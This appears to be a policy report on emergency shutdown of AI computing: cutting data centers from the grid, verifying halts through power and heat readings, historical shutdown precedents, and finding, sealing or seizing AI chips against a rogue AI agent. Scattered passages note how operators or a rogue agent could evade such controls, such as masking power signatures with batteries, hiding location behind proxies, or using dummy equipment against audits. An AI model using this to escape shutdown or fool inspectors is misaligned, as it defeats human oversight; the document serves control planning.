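A grid must match supply to demand from second to second. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, power plants briefly produce too much, their turbines speed up, and the frequency of the current rises above 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. Either change can damage equipment or cause more customers and power plants to disconnect, which is how the first wave of disconnections on July 22 triggered the second. The more demand drops at once, the harder it is for operators to take enough supply offline in time (The Wall Street Journal, *A New Threat to Power Grids*, 2026).

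PJM handled the event well that morning. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in July 2024, and operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. But PJM is large and has strong links to its neighbors. Texas has a smaller grid with few outside connections, and its operator, ERCOT, has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put the system at risk of failure. Two or three of the biggest planned campuses could together use that much, so cutting them all off at once to stop an AI system might black out Texas.

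Grid operators can reduce this danger by cutting sites off in stages. The two main data center clusters in northern Virginia have peak loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, according to Dominion Energy, the local utility. If PJM disconnected 1,000 MW every ten minutes, it would finish in a little over an hour. It would be safer still if the data centers first reduced their computing gradually while power plants lowered their output to match. A gradual shutdown would suit a pause announced in advance. Against a rogue agent, an hour would probably be too long, and the first disconnections would warn it.

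Reconnecting the sites also needs planning. NERC has identified uncontrolled reconnection as a further problem, because large loads disturb voltage and the balance between supply and demand when they return, just as they do when they disconnect. So after a false alarm, the authorities could not simply reconnect every site at once.

Planned federal rules requiring data centers to stay connected through brief faults would make another accident like the one on July 22 less likely, but they would not make it any safer for an official to disconnect several gigawatts on purpose. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for large computing loads by December 31, 2026. The requirements to stay connected should follow in 2027, according to PJM.

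A power cut also stops everything else in the building. According to Dominion's presentation, the two Virginia clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. This often-repeated figure is probably too high, but banks, hospitals and governments far from Virginia certainly depend on computers there. In a colocation building, a rogue agent might occupy one row of machines and a payment processor the next. The Energy Department could exempt an air traffic control center from its July order because the center has an address. Exempting the software that controllers use is harder, because it may run in several data centers, perhaps including the one that officials want to turn off. Switching off only the agent's racks would avoid this problem, but someone inside the building would have to do it.

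### What power and heat readings can verify

People outside the site also have to be convinced that a halt is real, and the Virginia events show how they can be misled by a utility's meter readings. On July 22, about 3,800 MW of demand disappeared from the grid in under two minutes. The machines were still running on batteries and diesel, but a foreign inspector who saw only Dominion's grid readings could not have told this from a shutdown of every affected data center.

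Inspectors therefore need to measure every source of power at a site, including its generators, batteries and any gas line. Fuel records would help, since even 1,000 H100s on diesel would use about 2,000 gallons a day. Heat provides a separate check. Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a site that draws 100 MW must get rid of about 100 MW of heat, whatever its source of power. If the site runs on diesel, waste heat from the engines raises the total to about 270 MW. A large site that secretly ran on generators during a halt would therefore be hotter than before, and thermal cameras would probably show it.

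Together, these measurements can show whether a large site is on or off and roughly how much computing it could be doing. A reading of 65 MW means that at most about 50,000 H100s are running under heavy load. The number may be lower, because idle machines, ordinary servers and cooling equipment also use power.

The readings reveal much less about what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips often work and pause together, so the site's power draw swings, but an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or pointless calculations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors would be better able to identify the work if they had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power readings that each known type of work produces at that site. The recordings would become less useful as the site's software changed.

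Grid regulators may soon provide a better list of the sites to measure. NERC is preparing to register large computing sites, and FERC wants NERC's criteria by March 1, 2027. Wharton describes a draft threshold of 50 MW, and Power Magazine describes one of 20 MW. A 20 MW site can power about 15,000 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's training limit in two days. The register would cover the biggest sites but miss many smaller ones that matter, as well as any campus with no grid connection. Inspectors would have to look for unregistered sites by other means, such as satellite images and records of chip sales.

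### When there is no single site to cut

All of this assumes that officials know where the dangerous system is running. RAND, an American research organization, examined the options that would remain if they did not. Its November 2025 study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three responses to an AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics over huge areas with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to hunt it down. The study found that each option would be very hard to carry out, might fail, and could do as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

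A global internet shutdown, which may sound like the mildest of the three, would require dozens of governments and a great many companies to act almost together. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and has no central switch, so one government or company that refused could leave a path open. A successful shutdown would also cut off hospitals, payments and supply chains, along with the engineers trying to find the AI. The copies already running would lose contact with each other, which might limit the damage they could do, but each could keep running for as long as its own machine had power.

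## Emergency shutdowns in other industries

In 2021 China used its electricity supply to shut down cryptocurrency mining, which resembles AI computing in some ways. In 2011 Germany closed its oldest nuclear reactors within days of the Fukushima accident, and on September 11, 2001, the United States grounded civilian aircraft in under three hours. In each case a government stopped a large industry at short notice, using equipment not designed for the purpose. The responses ranged from full compliance to widespread hiding, and the later costs ranged from nothing to billions.

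### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses to find a number that fits a set rule. Whoever finds one adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. Analysts measure the combined guessing speed of all the machines, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second.

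The Chinese government disliked the financial speculation around cryptocurrency and the electricity used to mine it, and left enforcement to the provinces. Inner Mongolia moved first, with a notice in March 2021 that closed its existing mines by April, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). In June the campaign reached Sichuan, a hydropower province with 10% of China's mining capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). An order obtained by the South China Morning Post required the local branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, to close 26 suspected mining firms by Sunday, June 20. Power companies also had to check their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report by June 25. Chinese media reported that electricity to all the province's mines stopped at midnight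 that Sunday, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

The provinces also dealt with mines that did not depend on the grid. Sichuan's order covered companies that generate power as well as those that deliver it (Huang 2021, *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*). Yunnan targeted mines that bought electricity directly from power stations (Fortune 2021). China had this reach because the state owned or closely supervised most of the companies involved. An American government would need similar reach to stop an AI campus with its own gas turbines.

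A national notice in September added a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour for cryptocurrency mines that had not yet closed. Sichuan set its own surcharge at 2 yuan, about three times the ordinary electricity price for businesses. Local officials had reasons to cooperate. Beijing would judge them partly on whether they kept new mines out, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) reports that the Communist Party expelled a former Jiangxi official whose offenses included supporting miners.

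The best-known figures on the results come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at Cambridge University, but the last row of this table is a separate industry estimate.

| Date | China's measured share of Bitcoin computing |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% |

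Part of the decline came before the ban (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*), but the ban still had a large and immediate effect. Global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, which roughly matched China's share just before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). Analysts calculate global hashrate from the speed at which new blocks appear, so miners cannot fake it by hiding their location. Most Chinese miners probably did switch off that month.

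The zero for July and August is much less believable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) doubts that miners could have found or built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's capacity within a month. It considers it more likely that many kept running, or soon restarted, behind foreign proxy servers that disguised their location, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The Centre's figures support this. China's reported hashrate rose from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September, but the whole network grew by only about 16 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere shut down many machines in the same weeks, about half of the Chinese total must have been running in August but counted under other countries.

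The figures for later months are also shaky. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that they are based on internet addresses from three or four mining pools (services through which miners combine their work), which together covered 32% to 38% of Bitcoin computing. Germany and Ireland regularly show up with several percent of the total, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. The researchers expect the method to work worst after a sudden shock such as a ban. Inspectors would face the same difficulty in an AI halt if they relied on location data that operators could falsify, because the halt would give operators a reason to do so.

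### Where the machines went, and how officials found the rest

Many miners moved abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border and Kazakh mining companies getting a flood of calls from owners who wanted space. Between April and August 2021, Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin computing rose from 8% to 18%, and the United States' share rose from 17% to 35%. By late December the network had recovered almost all its lost capacity. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains why this recovery was to be expected. Mining equipment is easy to move, and Bitcoin pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so every miner who stops raises the earnings of those who continue.

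Miners who stayed in China had to hide from investigators who could trace a miner's connection to a mining pool and from there find the electricity account. Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining, a fifth of them at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). The miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's demand. That is about 2.4 kilowatts per address, roughly what one mining machine draws.

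The same electricity would run about 8,300 H100s, which, if they were in one place, could reach the 10²⁴-FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than four days. Investigators would not find such a site by looking at a province's total electricity demand. They could not count on network traffic either, because a secret training run needs hardly any contact with the outside, unlike a miner, who has to communicate with a mining pool all day.

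A large AI training cluster is much harder to assemble than a mining operation. A mining machine works alone and needs only a socket, a fan and a modest internet connection, so 4,500 of them can run in separate closets. A large training run needs thousands of chips, fast links and many megawatts at one site. Smugglers do move chips across borders, but the buyer then has to rebuild the cluster, which takes far longer than plugging in a mining machine. Inference is closer to mining because it can run on a few chips in a back room, and better methods of distributed training would make training more like mining too.

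AI chips are harder to suppress than Bitcoin machines in one respect, because the GPUs in an AI data center have many other buyers. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares Bitcoin, whose machines can do nothing else, with Ethereum, whose miners at the time used GPUs. Bitcoin's hashrate fell 51% from its May peak and Ethereum's fell 26%. Bitcoin mining also became more concentrated for over six months, by about as much as if 13 equal producers had shrunk to 11, while Ethereum's concentration hardly changed. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to the GPUs, which owners can resell, put to other uses or replace with rented ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only two networks and Ethereum was less exposed to China in the first place.

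Ju and colleagues also studied the German cloud company Hetzner's decision in November 2022 to block servers that were helping to run Solana, another cryptocurrency network. Operators holding about a fifth of the network's voting stake dropped out the same day. By their estimate, Solana's spread of operators recovered in about 49 days, because the operators could move to other companies' servers. Someone who runs an open-weight AI model on rented computers could do the same. A cloud provider can stop a customer much faster than a provincial government can, but the customer will soon be running again unless other providers block the customer too.

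Five years after the ban, miners still operate in China. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that the country ranks third in the world with about 115 EH/s. That is twice the entire network's hashrate at its low point in June 2021, though newer machines do far more work per unit of electricity. Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and the estimate is no easier to check than Cambridge's. He also reports that mining has grown in Venezuela, which reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, and explains that the state does most of the mining there. A government that bans AI training might similarly exempt itself.

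Chinese officials did adapt their methods. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told every data center operator in the city to search its premises for cryptocurrency miners and sign a pledge that it had none (*关于签署不参与虚拟货币"挖矿"行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022). Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record. This made people with access to the machines responsible for finding the miners. A national AI pause could copy the idea cheaply, although a pledge would do little to stop an operator who wants to cheat.

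The Chinese government faced almost no liability in court for the ban. Judges began to treat cryptocurrency mining contracts as void because they violated public order, and in one case they refused to compensate a company whose machines had stood idle during power failures. Few democracies could expect their courts to favor the government this much, as Germany's experience shows.

### Germany's order to close its oldest reactors

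Within days of the March 11, 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on operating Germany's oldest reactors. It idled eight of them, according to *Editorial* (2013) in the German energy-law journal ZNER, though some were already offline for other reasons. The shutdown orders had to come from the German states, which supervise nuclear plants. On March 18 the environment ministry of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to shut down both reactors at its Biblis plant.

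RWE obeyed the shutdown order and then sued. It could hardly have disobeyed, because Germany had only 17 working reactors, each with a license, a state supervisor who knew its staff, and a grid connection that would have shown at once whether it was running. A reactor also cannot be moved by truck, and its owner will need the regulator's goodwill again.

Hesse's highest administrative court ruled on February 27, 2013 that the order to close the Biblis nuclear plant was unlawful, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The federal administrative court dismissed the state's appeal that December. The ministry had made a procedural error by not consulting RWE before issuing the order, as World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* explains. The Hesse court also found that the ministry had no legal grounds for the closure, according to Power Magazine's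 *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. Nothing had changed at Biblis in March 2011 when the accident happened in Japan, and the states had acted without independent advice on the safety of their own plants.

By then the rulings could not restart the two Biblis reactors, because their right to operate had expired on August 6, 2011, under a new nuclear law. The Hesse government confirmed this in *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis*, a reply to the state parliament. The unlawful order had therefore achieved its purpose by keeping the plant shut until parliament could pass a statute. In *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, Schmitt, Gremmels and other opposition members of the Hesse parliament warned that RWE might claim damages. The company did, but later dropped the claim as part of a wider settlement with the federal government.

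Germany's large compensation payments were for the permanent phase-out under the August statute. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that parliament had to provide a remedy for companies that had lost electricity quotas promised to them in 2002, or had invested in their plants after parliament extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. In 2020 the same court rejected a first compensation law. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total, including €1.4 billion for the Swedish utility Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE.

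The largest AI campuses are vulnerable to shutdown in some of the same ways as reactors, because they are few, fixed and conspicuous. Project Jupiter in New Mexico is planned at 2.5 gigawatts, about as much as the two Biblis reactors could produce together. But AI campuses do not need a license to train models, and no public official already knows what is happening inside them. A government could probably make their owners stop, though it would first have to find out what they were running.

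The Biblis judgment also shows the legal risk of ordering a pause after someone else's accident. If one laboratory's model caused a disaster, ministers would want to stop every similar model at once, and each of the other developers could point out that nothing had gone wrong at its own sites. A government could reduce the risk by giving each company even a day to respond, asking a technical agency for a written opinion, and passing a statute quickly. These steps are impractical when a rogue agent is loose, but a national pause can usually wait a day. Germany owed most of its phase-out payments because the phase-out took away electricity quotas it had promised power companies in 2002. Governments that are now promising power, land and permits to AI developers may be taking on similar liabilities.

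### Clearing the sky on September 11, 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control. On the morning of September 11, 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center, at 8:46 and 9:03. At about 9:25, the FAA's national command center stopped all takeoffs. At 9:42, the center learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

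The 9/11 Commission called the landing order unprecedented and found that about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. By about 12:15 p.m., no ordinary civilian flights remained over the mainland. Canadian controllers took in more than 200 flights from overseas at short notice.

No one had rehearsed this, and it was Sliney's first day as operations manager. It worked because the people and equipment were already in place for ordinary traffic. The command center could reach about 20 regional centers, each regional center divided its airspace among controllers, and each controller was already talking by radio to the pilots in his sector. The pilots were legally required to follow the controller's instructions, and the controller could see on radar whether they did. Sliney also had enough authority to give the order without waiting for a minister or a judge. The planes would have had to land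 within hours anyway, as they ran short of fuel.

The order did not stop the hijacked planes. Hijackers had switched off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers, on three of the four planes. Controllers lost track of one of them for 36 minutes as it flew toward Washington. The last plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. Similarly, in a general halt to AI, every law-abiding company might well switch off while a rogue agent or a determined cheat carried on. The halt could still help, because an unexplained electrical load would stand out more if nearly all data centers were off, just as an intruder is easier to see in an empty sky.

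Another chain of command failed that same morning. To get help from fighter aircraft, controllers had to pass a request through several levels of the FAA to the Pentagon, and the commission found this procedure completely unsuited to this kind of attack. The air force had nine minutes' warning of the first crash and none of the other three. The same agency landed 4,500 aircraft under the same pressure. The difference was that controllers gave pilots instructions constantly but hardly ever called for fighters.

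Data centers have nothing like the FAA's command center. PJM can reach the large ones in its region about electricity, and OpenAI is deciding who may stop its own test runs, but no official in Washington could contact all the major AI sites within an hour and check whether they had obeyed a shutdown order. A government could build most of that capacity without governed chips. It would need a register of sites, a contact at each site who can be reached at night, a named official with the power to give the order, remote power readings, and regular drills. The drills may matter most, given what happened to the request for fighters.

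Restarting flights took much longer than stopping them. Commercial flights gradually resumed from September 13 under new security rules. On September 22 the president signed a law that gave the airlines up to $5 billion for their losses, including those from the grounding order, and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Congress settled the question of compensation in eleven days, compared with ten years in Germany, though the airlines had a great deal of public sympathy and were close to collapse.

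### What predicts obedience, hiding and lawsuits

Three cases can't prove a rule, but they do suggest which features of an industry to look at before ordering a halt. This table compares them with two kinds of AI site:

| What officials want to stop | Do they have a list? | Can it move or hide? | What happens if the owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining machines | Of the larger mines | Easily | It keeps earning |
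| Reactors | Yes | No | It keeps running |
| Airliners | Yes, nearly all on radar | Rarely, and not for long | It has to land within hours |
| Large AI training site | Partial | Only over months | It keeps running |
| Small AI cluster | No | Fairly easily | It keeps running |

Severe penalties seem to matter less for obedience than an existing relationship between the official and the operator. China threatened cryptocurrency miners with ruinous electricity prices and confiscation, and many hid. RWE closed its reactors even though the German government's legal position was weak. Anthropic acted similarly in June 2026, when it gave in to an order of doubtful legality from a government it would have to deal with for years. A small firm that rents a few dozen GPUs and has never met a regulator is in the same position as the miners.

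Evasion depends on the smallest amount of equipment worth hiding and on what it earns. A single Bitcoin machine is worth hiding and earns hard-to-trace money every day, whereas frontier training still takes thousands of chips, which earn nothing until the model is finished. A training pause should therefore hold better than China's mining ban did, at least among companies, though a ban on running existing models might do no better. The Chinese case is little guide to how a state would behave if it wanted a secret model for its own use, because that state would not care about daily earnings and could keep investigators away.

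Legal cost had little to do with how fast the government acted, since the American closure was the fastest of the three and seems to have produced no serious challenge to the order itself. Germany lost in court over Biblis because the ministry skipped a hearing and lacked grounds specific to the plant, and it paid compensation for the phase-out because it had taken back earlier promises. For AI, Congress could decide in advance who pays if an emergency order turns out to be mistaken. Colgan and colleagues expect a utility's lawyers to ask about this before they let anyone cut off a customer, and having the answer in law could save hours.

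## Finding, seizing and sealing chips: smuggling cases and nuclear safeguards

German regulators knew where every reactor was, but no government has a comparable list of AI chips, so officials would have to find the chips before they could seize or seal them. They would have fairly good estimates of how many chips exist and who bought them, but would know much less about which buildings the chips are in.

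### How many chips there are, and who has them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI. About 16 million of those were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale into service. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is now equal to nearly 50 million H100s. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic rather than 16-bit, but this makes little difference for most recent models.

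Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so an order to seal the chips that run its models would have to go to those two companies. Amazon and Google also use their chips for other customers and for their own products, such as the systems that choose advertisements.

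The chips are also concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records, which cover the market well because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

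Much less is known about individual buildings. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, account for about 27% of deployed capacity. Only three of them are in China. Scher and colleagues argue in MIRI's draft treaty that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips, but they base this on a curve fitted to the clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Researchers can include only clusters they have heard about, so the curve probably understates the number of small and secret clusters.

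### Methods for finding the rest

An appendix to the draft treaty sets out how governments could search for chips, starting with records. Everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report them, and investigators would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Any chip that was sold but not reported would be a lead. Foreign verifiers would see only samples of the sales data, but Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through a company that kept records.

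Satellites and electricity data help find big sites. A building with 10,000 H100s usually has its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. A state could bury the power line, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. It could also hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so the appendix suggests that inspectors visit every aluminum smelter.

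For smaller sites, investigators would depend mostly on human sources. They could interview cooling technicians and equipment sellers, protect whistleblowers, and pose as buyers to get into smuggling networks. Governments could also require a firmware update that reports a chip's location and bundle it with security patches that owners want. Owners could refuse the update, though, and a state could probably defeat it.

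The appendix rates each method at five cluster sizes, from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These are the sizes at which it considers a method very useful:

| Method | For a government at home | For foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | All sizes | All sizes |
| Sales records | 1,000 and above | All sizes |
| Physical inspection | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | Supporting role only |
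| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity monitoring | Supporting role only | 10,000 and above |
| Whistleblowers | Supporting role only | All sizes |
| Black market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Paying owners to hand chips in | 16 to 100 | Supporting role only |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | Not used |

These ratings are judgments, and the one for mandatory reporting looks generous, since a state hiding a site will not report it. Without the reports, foreign verifiers looking for a site with 1,000 chips would have to rely on sales records, black market intelligence and whistleblowers, and could inspect the site only once they had an address.

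Under the appendix's schedule, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would have two years, although the treaty itself sets a deadline of 120 days for all of them. On the first day, officials would also go to the largest sites to stop anyone from taking chips out. This pace depends on Scher and colleagues' assumption that governments already know where the clusters above 1,000 are when the treaty takes effect, which would not be true in a sudden crisis.

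### Smuggling as a measure of what escapes

American export controls have partly tested the paper trail. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

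Epoch AI made the estimate by combining two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, then discounts for false allegations and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close.

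Earlier estimates also agree, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk later based its own estimate on that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the gray market.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 and believe restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. The customs category they use also includes ordinary servers, but the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far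 too much for ordinary ones.

The main criminal cases show how the chips got through:

- In Operation Gatekeeper, which American prosecutors announced in December 2025, smugglers allegedly moved $160 million of hardware through Thailand and Singapore. According to Live in the Future, they relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and staged sham inspections.
- In March 2026, police arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse him and two colleagues of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the alleged use of forged documents and of dummy equipment to pass audits.
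- In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, or about 1,040 chips at eight per server. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).
- On October 1, 2026, the FBI's investigation of Greg Lui, who owns a Californian technology company, led to his arrest over more than $300 million of servers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

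Many chips are also unaccounted for at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Those shipments contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Counting chips can reveal such a shortfall without showing where the chips went. The missing 50,000 may be in China, or in a warehouse or building that Nvidia did not visit.

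Even the 3% that Epoch AI estimates would matter a great deal for a halt, because 660,000 H100-equivalents could fill 660 hidden sites of 1,000 each, and each site could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in a month. But these chips were smuggled into China, where selling them is legal. If China had signed a treaty and wanted it to work, its police could raid the gray market and question the buyers. The smuggling estimate therefore probably overstates how many chips private owners could hide from cooperating governments. It is a poor guide to how many chips a state could hide for itself, since such a state would not need to forge export papers or advertise for customers.

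The cases also suggest that uncovering smuggling through records is slow. Prosecutors say the Supermicro diversion took place in 2024 and 2025, but the arrests came in March 2026. Epoch AI points out that detecting past smuggling is easier than intercepting a shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals. A treaty body could use such evidence to punish a violation, but a training run on the smuggled chips might have finished long before.

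The dummy equipment in the Supermicro case suggests that counting boxes would not be enough to verify a halt. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers against sales records, open some of the machines, and briefly run a known calculation on a random sample before sealing them.

### Why sites that run models are harder to see

Copies of a finished model do not have to exchange data with each other, as the chips in a training run do, so a company can put them in many buildings close to its users. A single server with eight H100s can run many large models. At the rate used earlier for whole sites, the eight chips draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger. No satellite would detect that, and a visitor might miss the server in a rented room full of ordinary ones.

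Many sites fall between the two extremes. Quartz reports Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, an average of about 3,200 per site. Sites of that size could train a banned model in under two weeks, but they are smaller than those for which the draft treaty describes satellites as very useful.

Better hardware is also making small sites more capable. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents counts only arithmetic, so a site at the limit can run considerably more agents on new chips than on actual H100s. Investigators searching for a rogue agent would have to look for smaller clusters each year.

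### Removing 100,000 chips, or sealing them where they stand

Suppose officials have found a site with 100,000 chips and its owner is cooperating. Nvidia's newer systems put 72 GPUs in one rack, so the chips fill about 1,400 racks. Each chip has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so the site has the capacity of about 230,000 H100s.

Seizure and sealing start in the same way. Guards control the exits, the operator moves any exempt services to other machines, and inspectors record and test the chips. To seal the racks, a team then has to:

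1. open the switches that feed the AI halls from the grid, the batteries and the generators, and lock them open;
2. disconnect each rack from its power supply;
3. unplug its network cables;
4. put seals on the rack's front and back doors, its power connection and its network panel;
5. install cameras that cover the aisles and the switches.

To remove the racks, the team must drain the liquid coolant, label and disconnect every cable, pack each rack in a crate, load it on a truck, and escort it to a guarded warehouse. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the servers weigh "nearly two tons". If a truck carries ten racks, the move takes 140 truckloads. If each crate needs 2.5 square meters, including its share of the aisles, the warehouse needs about 3,500 square meters, or half a soccer field.

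The labor figures below are unmeasured assumptions: four people take six hours to remove, pack and load a rack, and two people take 45 minutes to disconnect and seal one.

| | Removal | Sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Labor per rack | 24 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total labor | About 33,000 hours | About 2,100 hours |
| Time for 200 people working ten hours a day | 17 days | 1 day |
| Truckloads | 140 | None |
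| Seals | 1,400, one per crate | 5,600, four per rack |
| Time the owner would need to restart | Weeks | About a day |

Even if both tasks took twice as long, sealing would take a couple of days and removal about a month. Officials could stop the computing well before the last seal was on, because they would first cut power to whole halls, which might take a dozen electricians a few hours. Seals on the hall switches alone would be weak protection, since someone inside could run a temporary cable around the switches. The sensible order is to cut power to the halls immediately, then disconnect and seal the racks one by one.

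A compromise is to remove only the switch trays that connect the chips within each rack. Nvidia's 72-chip system has nine per rack, so this would mean moving about 12,500 trays instead of 1,400 racks. Training a large model without the trays would be far slower. The owner could get around this by hiding spare trays, so inspectors would have to track those too.

### Compensation, damage and reversal

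Sealing chips is much easier to reverse after a false alarm than seizing them. The chips stay with their owner, and the site could be working again in about a day. The machines still need to stay dry and their coolant needs upkeep, and a long idle period may damage some of them. Removing them adds the risks of leaks, bent connectors and jolts in transit. After a mistaken seizure, the owner would have to wait weeks for technicians to reinstall and test everything.

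AI chips lose value quickly, even while seized or sealed. A chip released after two years under seal would compete with much better ones. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. That would clearly cover chips the government removed and kept, but owners of sealed chips would have to argue that a long enough seal also amounts to taking them.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy some chips outright and let other owners keep theirs in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody could repair them in secret. At Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, or about $31,000 per chip, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion, and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost over $600 billion. Buyouts are therefore realistic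 for universities and small firms, whose clusters are also the hardest to find, but the big cloud companies' chips would have to stay where they are.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras

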